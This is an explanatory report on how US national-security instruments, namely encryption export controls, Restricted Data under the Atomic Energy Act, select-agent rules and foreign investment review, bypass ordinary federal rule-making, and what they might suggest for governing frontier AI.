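# Governing technology risks through US national-security law: encryption, nuclear secrets, dangerous pathogens, foreign investment and what they suggest for frontier AI

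## National-security instruments and the ordinary path of a federal rule

National-security law gives the United States government power to restrict what private people and companies do with a dangerous technology, often without the steps required for an ordinary regulation. The government has used such powers several times since the 1940s. Congress made most information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. For years the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the same rules as exports of weapons. Laboratories must register with the federal government before they keep certain pathogens and toxins, and a committee of federal departments can delay a foreign company's purchase of an American company.

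Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has revived interest in these older regimes. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI examined how far the government could go in tracking and licensing such models without a new statute. It concluded that a full licensing regime would need one. It also ranked the government's existing powers, with export controls near the top and foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and the select agent rules for pathogens further down.

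In this comparison, a national-security instrument is a legal power to restrict private activity that rests on a finding about national security and is exempt from some or all of the usual steps for making a rule. An airport security rule that goes through public comment and full court review doesn't qualify, because it rests on such a finding but follows the usual steps. Instruments vary in how much of the ordinary procedure they avoid. The health and agriculture departments put their lists of dangerous pathogens out for public comment, much as they would any other rule, while a president who blocks a corporate takeover uses almost none of that procedure.

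### The ordinary path

A rule starts with a statute, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The statute's wording sets what the agency may regulate and what it must show before doing so. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, expect the change to make agencies justify their rules more fully.

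Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs most federal rule-making, the agency must then publish a proposed rule, take written comments, and explain its reasoning when it issues the final version. The comments become part of the record that a court later reviews, and the court can block the rule if the agency failed to address a serious objection. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not reasonably answered the comments it received.

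The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant federal rules before they are published. It has between forty and sixty staff and belongs to the White House budget agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its present role comes from President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which requires agencies to send OIRA the draft of any "significant" rule before proposing it and again before making it final. A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, materially harm a sector, clash with another agency's work, alter the budgetary impact of federal benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. OIRA normally has 90 days to respond, and the agency may not publish the rule in the meantime. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go to the president. Afterwards, the agency must publicly identify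 the changes OIRA requested. Clinton's order exempted the independent regulatory commissions from this review, but President Trump extended it to them by a further order in February 2025.

For rules that reach the $100 million threshold, the agency must also prepare a regulatory impact analysis. It estimates the rule's benefits and costs, quantifying them as far as feasible, does the same for reasonable alternatives (doing less, or using something other than regulation), and explains why it prefers the option it chose. OMB's guidance for these analyses is Circular A-4.

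In April 2023 President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million, and that November OMB replaced the 2003 edition of Circular A-4. Trump rescinded the higher threshold in January 2025 and, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), ordered OMB to revoke the new circular. The $100 million threshold and the 2003 circular were therefore back in force when Graham and Noe published in March 2026, and no later change has been found. Clinton's order also stands, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, though agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one.

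The choice of edition matters most for harms far in the future. The 2003 circular calls for results at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the 2023 edition used a single rate of 2 per cent. Preventing $1 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth about $552 million today at 2 per cent, $412 million at 3 and $131 million at 7. The discount rate can therefore determine whether the estimated benefits of a rule against a distant catastrophe exceed its costs.

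Security rules are harder to assess because nobody knows how likely an attack is. An agency can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much a rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and the attack it guards against would do $50 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by 0.2 percentage points. Whether it would do so is still a judgement, but readers can see what the agency is assuming.

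The ordinary path does not reliably produce good cost estimates. Graham and Noe cite a survey by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, which found that only two of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 fully quantified both costs and benefits. Graham and Noe both served at OIRA and warn that this may bias them, but they criticize the system they helped to run, saying that agencies do too little analysis and often do it poorly. The path does produce a published justification that outsiders can challenge.

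People whom a rule injures can sue under the APA, which requires judges to set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency must consider all relevant factors. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), it held that EPA acted unlawfully by refusing to consider cost under a statute that required it to regulate if "appropriate and necessary". Clinton's order plays no direct part in such cases, since section 10 gives nobody a right to enforce it. Challengers can instead raise cost under the statute behind the rule or the APA's ban on arbitrary action.

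It is not yet clear how far judges will take this. Graham and Noe argue that *Loper Bright* all but requires agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless a statute forbids it. Some cases support them. In early 2026, for example, a Texas court threw out a merger-notification rule partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relation to its costs. But most of the recent decisions they cite for this point come from the federal appeals court that covers Texas and its neighbours, or from trial courts beneath it, and courts elsewhere may not follow.

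Congress can also cancel a finished rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, after which the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation. Presidents had signed forty-two of these resolutions by February 4, 2026, including thirty-eight signed by Trump. Cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in the procedure, so Congress can cancel even a rule with large net benefits.

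### Four ways off the path

Officials have real reasons to avoid the ordinary path. Proposing a rule warns foreign governments and smugglers of what is coming and gives them months to stockpile. The evidence may also be classified, and officials could then say very little in public without exposing a source. Haste is a weaker reason than secrecy, because the ordinary path already allows for emergencies. The APA lets an agency skip comment for good cause, and under the White House order an agency facing an emergency need only notify OIRA as soon as possible and do what analysis is practicable. The drawback of leaving the ordinary path is that a mistaken control may last as long as the officials behind it believe in it.

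The oldest exemption from the ordinary process is in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) itself, whose rule-making section does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. An agency that relies on this exemption can issue a binding rule without proposing it, taking comments, or waiting the usual 30 days before it takes effect. The exemption covers only procedure. Someone harmed by the rule can still ask a court to find it arbitrary, and can dispute whether it involved a military or foreign affairs function.

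Clinton's order has an exclusion that looks much the same but has a different boundary. Section 3(d)(2) takes rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function" out of OIRA review, and then puts two groups back in: procurement rules, and rules on the import or export of non-defence articles and services. So a State Department rule on weapons exports can bypass OIRA, while a Commerce Department rule on exports of commercial goods with military uses cannot do so on this ground. A technology's place on one list or the other can decide whether OIRA sees the rule. Encryption crossed that line in 1996, when Clinton, in an order that the U.S. Code reprints, moved commercial encryption products from State's munitions controls to Commerce's export rules. (OIRA's administrator can also exempt further categories of rule, under section 3(d)(4).)

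Commerce's export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, have their own, more extensive exemption. Since 2018 they have rested on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) describes as deliberately broad. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions under the Act are exempt from most of the APA, including the notice-and-comment requirement and the provisions for judicial review. This combines oddly with Clinton's order, under which a major export rule may still go to OIRA with an estimate of its costs, a step no outsider can enforce. The public has no right to comment on the rule, and an exporter cannot bring the usual claim that it is arbitrary.

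Congress did restore some requirements for "emerging and foundational technologies". Before Commerce controls such a technology under ECRA's special process, it must allow a comment period and consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. This is a rough cost-benefit test, but because the APA's review provisions do not apply, it is hard to see who could enforce it.

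An agency can also avoid making a rule by instructing companies individually. Clinton's order covers only statements of "general applicability and future effect", which excludes an instruction to one company. Commerce can send what exporters call an "is informed" letter, which, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, advises a person or company that a given action requires a licence. The letter is not public, so competitors and customers may learn of it late or never. Commerce has used such letters on makers of AI chips. A letter needs no regulatory impact analysis even if it costs its recipient well over $100 million, because that threshold applies to rules. In most fields a company could challenge an individual order under the APA, but ECRA rules this out for export letters. A presidential order blocking a takeover can't be challenged under the APA either, because the president is not an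 "agency" under that act.

### Comparing the four regimes

A regime may use one of these exits without the others, so comparing regimes means asking the same questions about each. Does the government control an object, a piece of information, the right to possess something, or the ownership of a company? What finding must someone make before the control applies, and does each decision need a new finding, or did Congress make a single permanent one? What costs did anyone count, in money or lost research, and did they publish the figures? Can a court, a congressional committee, or another department with a veto check the result?

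The answer to the last question often lies within the executive branch. For example, the State Department needs the Defense Department's concurrence to designate an item as a defence article, under a delegation in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*. This is a real check, but it consists of one department's security officials reviewing the decisions of another's, and neither group has much reason to speak for the exporter.

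| Regime | Main statute | Agency | Thing controlled | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Arms Export Control Act until 1996; then mainly emergency economic powers; ECRA since 2018 | State until 1996; Commerce since | Sending encryption products, software or technology abroad, or releasing controlled technology to foreign persons | State listed munitions with Defense's concurrence; Commerce now sets the controls and issues licences, in consultation with other departments |
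| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954 | Atomic Energy Commission at first; now the Department of Energy | Information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy | Congress, by defining the category; Energy decides what to release, jointly with Defense where the information mainly concerns military use |
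| Select agents | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 | Health and Human Services; Agriculture | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | The two departments list agents and register laboratories; the Justice Department screens the people who want access |
| Foreign investment review | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress widened in 2007 and 2018 | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), with Treasury in the chair | Foreign takeovers of US businesses, and some smaller investments and property deals | The committee clears a deal or sets conditions; only the president can prohibit it |

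## Controlling exports: encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history its users were governments with secrets to protect, and the State Department put it on the US Munitions List, the list of weapons that nobody may export without the department's permission. The entry covered any equipment or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", regardless of how the buyer meant to use it. When banks and software companies began building encryption into ordinary products, such as office programs that could scramble their own files, the entry already covered those products, and no official had to find that they were weapons.

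The protection a product gives depends largely on the length of its key. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper can try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second and could have tried them all in 15 days. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many possible values. The student's machine would need about 2,750 years to try them all, though an intelligence agency could use thousands of faster machines. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 13 million years even with a billion computers, each a billion times faster than the student's, so an attacker would have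 to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

### Licensing software as a weapon

Until 1983, every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department. The rules then loosened in stages, which the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes in detail. The council advises the government on science, and Congress had asked it to review encryption policy.

A company first had to learn which list the State Department would apply to its product. The Commerce Department kept a separate list, with less strict rules, for "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, State would transfer mass-market programs to Commerce's list if they used 40-bit keys and one of two named ciphers. To prove that a program qualified, the company encrypted test data with a key that State supplied and sent back the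 result. State published these conditions in a departmental newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and guessed that the figure was a political compromise.

Stronger encryption products generally stayed on the Munitions List. Their makers applied to State's Office of Defense Trade Controls, which relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for technical review. A licence named the foreign recipient and the permitted uses, and the exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract. State had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review its decision. Commerce, by contrast, had 120 days to decide on an ordinary dual-use item and needed specific grounds to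 refuse, and courts could review its decisions.

In practice, the State Department usually let American-controlled firms and banks use stronger encryption abroad, often 56-bit DES. But the written rules did not mention this, so a company could not know in advance whether a given customer qualified. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at a customer-support office in China, where intruders apparently copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

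The controls also affected products that did not encrypt anything themselves. State and the NSA claimed authority over software with a "socket" into which a user could plug encryption from elsewhere, although the regulations did not mention sockets. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid legal trouble. Commerce's less strict rules in principle covered identity-checking products, but much of the industry either did not know this or did not trust it.

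### The argument for the controls

The case for restricting exports was that intelligence agencies need to be able to read foreign messages. Because much of the world buys its computer products from American companies, the argument went, limiting those companies' exports would keep foreign messages readable.

Intelligence agencies' dependence on readable messages is the easiest part of the argument to accept. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which contains the export chapter, assumes that widespread encryption would damage intelligence gathering. Senior intelligence officials conceded that their ability to intercept communications would eventually decline whatever the government did, and they wanted the controls to delay that decline.

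The claim about American products was also fairly strong in 1996. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. The Commerce Department and the NSA had looked for general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption and found none. Critics could point to hundreds of foreign encryption products, but a specialist tool is a poor substitute for encryption inside a program that people already use. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption enough to matter.

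It is much less clear that this preserved access to the messages that mattered most. Major powers built their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. The low use of encryption abroad does not prove that the controls worked, because Americans rarely used it either, though they were free to. According to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, the Clinton administration sought no law restricting encryption at home. The committee thought that public indifference and the export rules both contributed to the low use. On this evidence, the controls probably did most to preserve access to the messages of people who had not thought hard about security.

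The committee identified another purpose of licensing, which was to let officials learn what was coming to market and give them a chance to influence it. A company that wanted to export had to bring its product to the government and explain how it worked, so licensing could serve this purpose without keeping encryption from anyone.

### Executive Order 13026

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton transferred commercial encryption to Commerce, leaving only encryption products designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List. In a memorandum to his departments, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), he cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the market's importance to the American economy, and said Commerce could now control these products without harming national security. It could do so partly because the accompanying Executive Order 13026, *Administration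 of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), removed several protections that Commerce's rules normally gave exporters.

| | Ordinary dual-use items at Commerce | Encryption moved there in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable foreign product is on sale | Commerce must consider this | Commerce may consider this |
| The software is already public | Commerce's rules generally do not apply | The rules still apply |
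| A foreign product contains only a little American content | The rules generally do not apply below a set share | The rules apply whatever the share, unless Commerce releases the item after a review |
| The Justice Department's role | No vote on licences | A vote on the boards that settle licence disputes |

The Justice Department's vote reflected a wider rationale for the controls. The memorandum cited international criminal organisations alongside foreign policy and national security, so the controls now served police work as well as espionage.

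The order removed the exporters' best argument, which was that comparable products were available outside American control. Export law normally treats such foreign availability as a reason to relax a restriction, because if a customer can buy the same thing in Germany, refusing an American company a licence costs it the sale and protects nobody. In section 1(a), Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that nobody could examine facts about foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information. He therefore suspended the foreign-availability provisions of the Export Administration Act, the statute behind Commerce's controls. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products, but did not have to grant a licence or lift a control because of them.

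There is a reasonable argument for the claim of secrecy. Two products may advertise the same key length even though the NSA knows how to break one of them. An official who explained in court why the foreign product was not comparable would in effect be warning its users to stop relying on it. The words "appear to be available" are consistent with that concern.

But the finding covered far more than that. Any customer can find out whether a foreign company sells an encryption program, at what price and with what key length. Commerce and the NSA had themselves released a study of the foreign market that January. Clinton could have kept the NSA's assessments of particular products secret and left the rest open to argument, or let judges read the sensitive evidence in private. Instead he closed the whole subject to argument. The harm finding might have been right, but an exporter who could point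 to many foreign competitors had nowhere to contest it.

The legal basis for the controls was also unusual. The Export Administration Act had expired in August 1994, and Clinton had kept its rules in force by declaring a national emergency. Clinton (1996) told Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* that the emergency arose from the act's expiry. Under the memorandum, if Congress replaced the act with a statute that did not allow adequate controls, encryption would go back on the Munitions List where the law permitted.

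### Trading licences for key recovery

The government also wanted companies to build a way for officials to read encrypted messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted it.

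In 1995 the administration revived the idea for software, offering to relax export controls on 64-bit programs if an approved party held a copy of the keys. By 1996 officials were calling this "key recovery", and the holder could be a private company, even the exporter if it met the government's standards. The Commerce Department put the policy into effect on December 30 through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Officials had to be able to obtain the readable text "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

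For two years, companies could export 56-bit products without a recovery feature if they promised to develop or market products that had one. To get permission, a company submitted its product for review along with a business plan for recoverable encryption. Commerce renewed the permission every six months if the company was meeting its plan's milestones. The bureau estimated that writing a plan would take 40 hours and each progress report eight.

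No statute required companies to make recoverable encryption, but the government used its power to withhold export licences to get them to do so. A company that sold one version of its product everywhere would also change what Americans used. In *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the plan would create a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards, and that international communications would stay vulnerable as long as the dominant manufacturers had to design for American export rules. The plan was also commercially weak, because foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid a product that let officials read their messages without their knowledge.

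Commerce made the rule effective on the day it appeared, using the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It invited comments afterwards, until mid-February. It also prepared a cost-benefit analysis, but it was available only by request from a named official.

### What counts as an export

Export law was developed for goods that cross a border, and encryption software did not fit it easily. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which the machine runs. Source code can therefore both explain a method and form a working part of a product. Clinton's order dealt with this by declaring that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed, so Commerce's usual exemptions for published material and university research would not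 apply.

The rule nevertheless left a printed book of encryption source code outside Commerce's control while covering a disk with identical text. State had drawn the same line in 1994, when an engineer named Philip Karn asked it about a cryptography textbook and a disk of the programs in it. The justification was that a disk, unlike a book, is ready to use. But anyone can scan or retype the book to make the disk, and the memorandum's own reason for controlling source code was that people could "easily and mechanically" convert it into a working program. Commerce recognized the problem and reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could scan.

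Posting code online counted as an export if people abroad could reach it, even if none of them ever downloaded it. Americans who wanted to share code online only with other Americans therefore had to take precautions against foreign access. A website could check that every requesting computer was in the United States, warn users about the export rules, and make each of them acknowledge the warning.

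Commerce's general rule also treats the release of controlled technology or software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The reasoning is that people take what they learn home with them, so their nationality predicts where the knowledge will go. An engineer who has settled in California may never take that knowledge home, but the employer still needs a licence.

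The 1996 rule applied this idea oddly, treating encryption software and encryption technology differently. It removed encryption software from the general definition and counted its transfer within the country as an export only if the recipient was an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. Encryption technology, meaning the know-how for developing or producing such products, stayed under the general definition. An American engineer in Boston could hand a German colleague a disk of encryption source code without exporting anything, but might need a licence to teach him unpublished techniques for writing it. If the colleague flew home with the disk, that was an export.

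### The 2000 liberalisation and what remains

By the time the two-year allowance for 56-bit products ended in December 1998, the government had begun to make exceptions for particular customers. It eventually exempted banks, medical users and online merchants from parts of the controls. On January 14, 2000, Commerce replaced these exceptions with a much broader permission in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer, and could sell widely available "retail" products to governments too. If Commerce had not objected within 30 days of a complete request, the company could start selling to non-government buyers. Restrictions on seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism stayed in place.

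Programmers who published source code for anyone to use no longer needed a review. They only had to send Commerce the web address or a copy of the code, and could do so by e-mail. The rule also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review. Those employees no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption, according to USIA (2000), the government's overseas information agency.

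Several pressures may explain why the government gave way. Looking back, the Solicitors Journal (2026) argues that strong encryption had become freely available around the world, so the controls hurt American companies and did almost nothing for security. Its main example is PGP, a free encryption program whose author the government investigated for exporting munitions. By 2000, foreign competition clearly worried Commerce, which promised in the rule to protect American exporters if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members. That promise is hard to reconcile with the 1996 finding that nobody could discuss foreign availability in public. Lawsuits and bills in Congress added to the pressure, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The policy was not a complete failure, since intelligence officials had asked for delay and the National Research Council thought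 they got some.

Commerce still controls encryption. The main permission is License Exception ENC, which allows exports without a licence if the exporter meets set conditions. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* gives the current text, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, last updated in February 2025. How much a company must tell the government depends on the product and the customer:

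- A US company can share encryption with its own subsidiaries, and with its foreign employees, contractors and interns, without reporting anything, so long as the use is internal.
- For many ordinary products, the exporter classifies the product itself, sends in a report and can sell at once.
- More sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment, encryption chips and unpublished source code, require a classification request. Exporters to most countries must wait 30 days, though they can sell many of these items immediately to customers in a listed group of countries. For some of them they must also report their sales twice a year.
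- The exporter still needs a licence for certain customers. These are mostly foreign governments outside the listed countries, according to the chart in BIS's *When a license is required*, but for a few items, such as products with an open socket for other people's encryption, they include private buyers there too.

The exception does not cover a few embargoed countries. It also bars releasing source code or technology to their nationals, so encryption controls still cover deemed exports. A company can now sell 128-bit encryption to most of the world, but the government still learns how the more sensitive products work. Companies send classification requests and reports to BIS, and an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews them.

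## Controlling information: Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act controls information in any medium, whereas the 1996 encryption rules covered source code on a disk but not in a printed book. Congress passed the Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act created a category of secret called Restricted Data, which can include the work of a scientist who has never taken government money or seen a classified document. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

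### What the definition covers

The U.S. Code defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of the following:

- The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Design includes the research behind a weapon as well as the drawings, and research includes theoretical analysis, so a calculation can qualify even if nobody builds anything. The missile or aircraft that carries the weapon doesn't count if it is a separate part.
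- The "production of special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium atoms that split most easily. Production includes separating and refining such material as well as making it in a reactor.
- The "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Read literally, this covers how an ordinary nuclear power station works.

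The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Reactor textbooks are legal because officials have released the information in them.

The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work, or whether publication would do harm. Lawyers and officials therefore describe Restricted Data as "born secret" or "born classified". Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that data meeting the definition belong to the category from the moment they originate, without any official's decision. On his reading, the government can remove information from the category but cannot add it. A person without a security clearance could even discover something and then have no right to possess it. The Act doesn't forbid the discovery, but it forbids telling anyone who lacks authorization.

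Most other American secrets are classified under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526. An official must first decide that a particular piece of information needs protection. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, so the order normally doesn't cover a private inventor's own work. For many of these secrets, classification ends automatically on a set date, while Restricted Data status never expires automatically. A president can rewrite the order alone but would need Congress to change the definition of Restricted Data.

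### Why Congress made the data secret from birth

Physicists were keeping nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, began urging colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission because he feared Nazi Germany would use them. His first attempts failed, partly because he could not reach agreement with French researchers. By June 1940 an American committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals published them.

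One of the papers the scientists held back reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is good evidence that withholding a scientific finding can slow a weapons programme, but the scientists who withheld this one did so by selecting particular papers, without a law that covered the whole subject.

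Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, proposed a narrower control that would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada, and Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to deal with it. The final Act put nearly all nuclear information into one category, on the reasoning that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. Secrecy from birth also rested on the assumption that a new discovery might be so important that it needed control at once.

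That last argument has some force, because nobody can undo a publication and an official can't classify a paper he has never seen. But it supports a waiting period for new discoveries better than indefinite secrecy. Two early critics, whom Quist quotes, compared the Act to a tribe that walls up the image of its war god in case someone copies it. The comparison points to a real weakness, since German chemists had discovered fission and scientists in other countries could repeat much of the rest.

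### The 1954 rewrite

By 1954 companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Neither was practical while reactor data stayed secret, and companies had seen little of that data except when they needed it for defence work.

In 1954 Congress kept the definition almost unchanged, adding weapons "design", but relaxed the test for releasing information. The 1946 Act had let the Atomic Energy Commission release data only if it could do so without "adversely affecting" the common defence and security. The 1954 Act requires only that publication pose no "undue risk", which lets officials accept some risk in return for a benefit. The Act also requires them to keep reviewing what is still secret.

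The Act also directs officials, in Section 2161 of the U.S. Code, to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information and so provide the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" on which progress depends. The 1946 version mentioned only scientific progress, and the 1954 Act added industrial progress and public understanding. Quist credits those additions as the basis for much of the declassification that followed. But the section only guides the officials who control the information, and they still decide how much openness is safe.

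Congress had assumed in the 1946 Act that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. It accepted that serious risk in the 1954 Act, which allowed such help and relied on safeguards to keep the material out of weapons. The civilian agreements still excluded information on how to design or make a weapon.

### How officials decide what stays secret

In 1974 Congress split the commission in two, and since 1977 the Department of Energy has held the commission's authority over Restricted Data. In 1998, 52 years after the original Act, the department first published regulations on how it classified and declassified this data. The current version is *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Part 1045 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

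Under the regulations, new information that falls within the definition is treated as secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether it should be. The director starts from lists of subjects presumed to be secret or open. Detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed secret. Basic science, most information about civilian power reactors, and anything solely about health, safety or the environment are presumed open.

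The director then considers the possible harms of publication, including helping another country or a terrorist group to build a weapon, and the possible benefits, including public discussion, economic growth and lower costs for government programmes. The director must also ask whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director may not classify the information. Officials also may not use classification to hide law-breaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

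This is a rough cost-benefit analysis that doesn't require dollar estimates. It is also hard to reconcile with the statute. If data become Restricted Data simply by meeting the definition, the director has no choice about classifying them and can lawfully consider only whether the department can release them without undue risk. Quist made this objection to the 1998 regulations and doubted that the Act lets officials resolve uncertainty in favour of openness. His reading fits the Act's wording better. The department's approach is more sensible, but it depends on a regulation that the department could change.

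In May, the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made Part 1045 lapse after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew the rule in July and is now pursuing nearly identical provisions through ordinary notice and comment, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, Congress's definition of Restricted Data would stay in force without the published limits on how officials apply it.

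In 1980 Congress created a more limited control for some other nuclear information. It let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, restrict unclassified details of how private plants protect themselves against theft and sabotage. The commission may do so only if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to" have a significant adverse effect. Congress rejected "could have" because it would have allowed secrecy even when there was not the slightest probability of harm. It also rejected "is likely to", which would have required a better than even chance. The definition of Restricted Data has no such threshold, and officials consider the probability of harm only when deciding whether to release information.

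If the Energy and Defense Departments disagree about publishing information on the military use of nuclear weapons, the president decides. The two departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. It is still secret despite the name, but people in the armed forces can see it with an ordinary military clearance. Anyone may propose that the Energy Department declassify something, and people with access may formally challenge a classification. For Restricted Data, the final administrative appeal goes to another Energy Department official.

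### Access, penalties and patents

To see Restricted Data, a person generally needs a security clearance and a reason to know the information. The fullest clearance is called Q. The 1954 Act led to a more limited clearance, called L, for less sensitive material. In April 1955 the commission began issuing access permits, which let companies use Restricted Data on civilian nuclear energy in their own businesses.

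The need-to-know rule came from the wartime bomb project. Quist reports that the rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

The criminal penalties depend mainly on what the person intended. Under section 2274 of title 42, anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. Section 2277 adds a fine for government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorized person, whatever their purpose. Under section 2280, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against someone who is about to break the law. Injunctions matter more for secrecy than punishment does, because a prison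 sentence can't make published information secret again.

Patents needed special treatment because an inventor normally receives a patent in return for publishing the invention. Section 2181 bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. It also revoked existing ones and promised their owners just compensation. Under section 2187, a Patent Compensation Board considers claims, and some inventors with no right to compensation can still apply for an award. The encryption controls offered exporters nothing comparable for lost sales.

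### Private enrichment and SILEX

For decades the government mostly controlled private nuclear information by asking for voluntary cooperation. In 1950 the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, so *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies researching gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, stopped when the commission asked them to. Because they complied, no court had to decide whether the Act could lawfully bind them.

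The best-known use of the power against private work concerns SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigns against excessive secrecy and nuclear proliferation. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that parts of the technology were Restricted Data.

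The definition plainly covers SILEX, since enriching uranium is producing special nuclear material. But the department didn't rely on the definition alone. Its regulations allow only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department must then announce the decision, but it doesn't have to reveal any details. So in practice an official decides whether to classify private work, even though the theory of secrecy from birth makes that decision unnecessary. This prevents junior officials from classifying inventors' work, but it doesn't make clear what inventors may publish while they wait.

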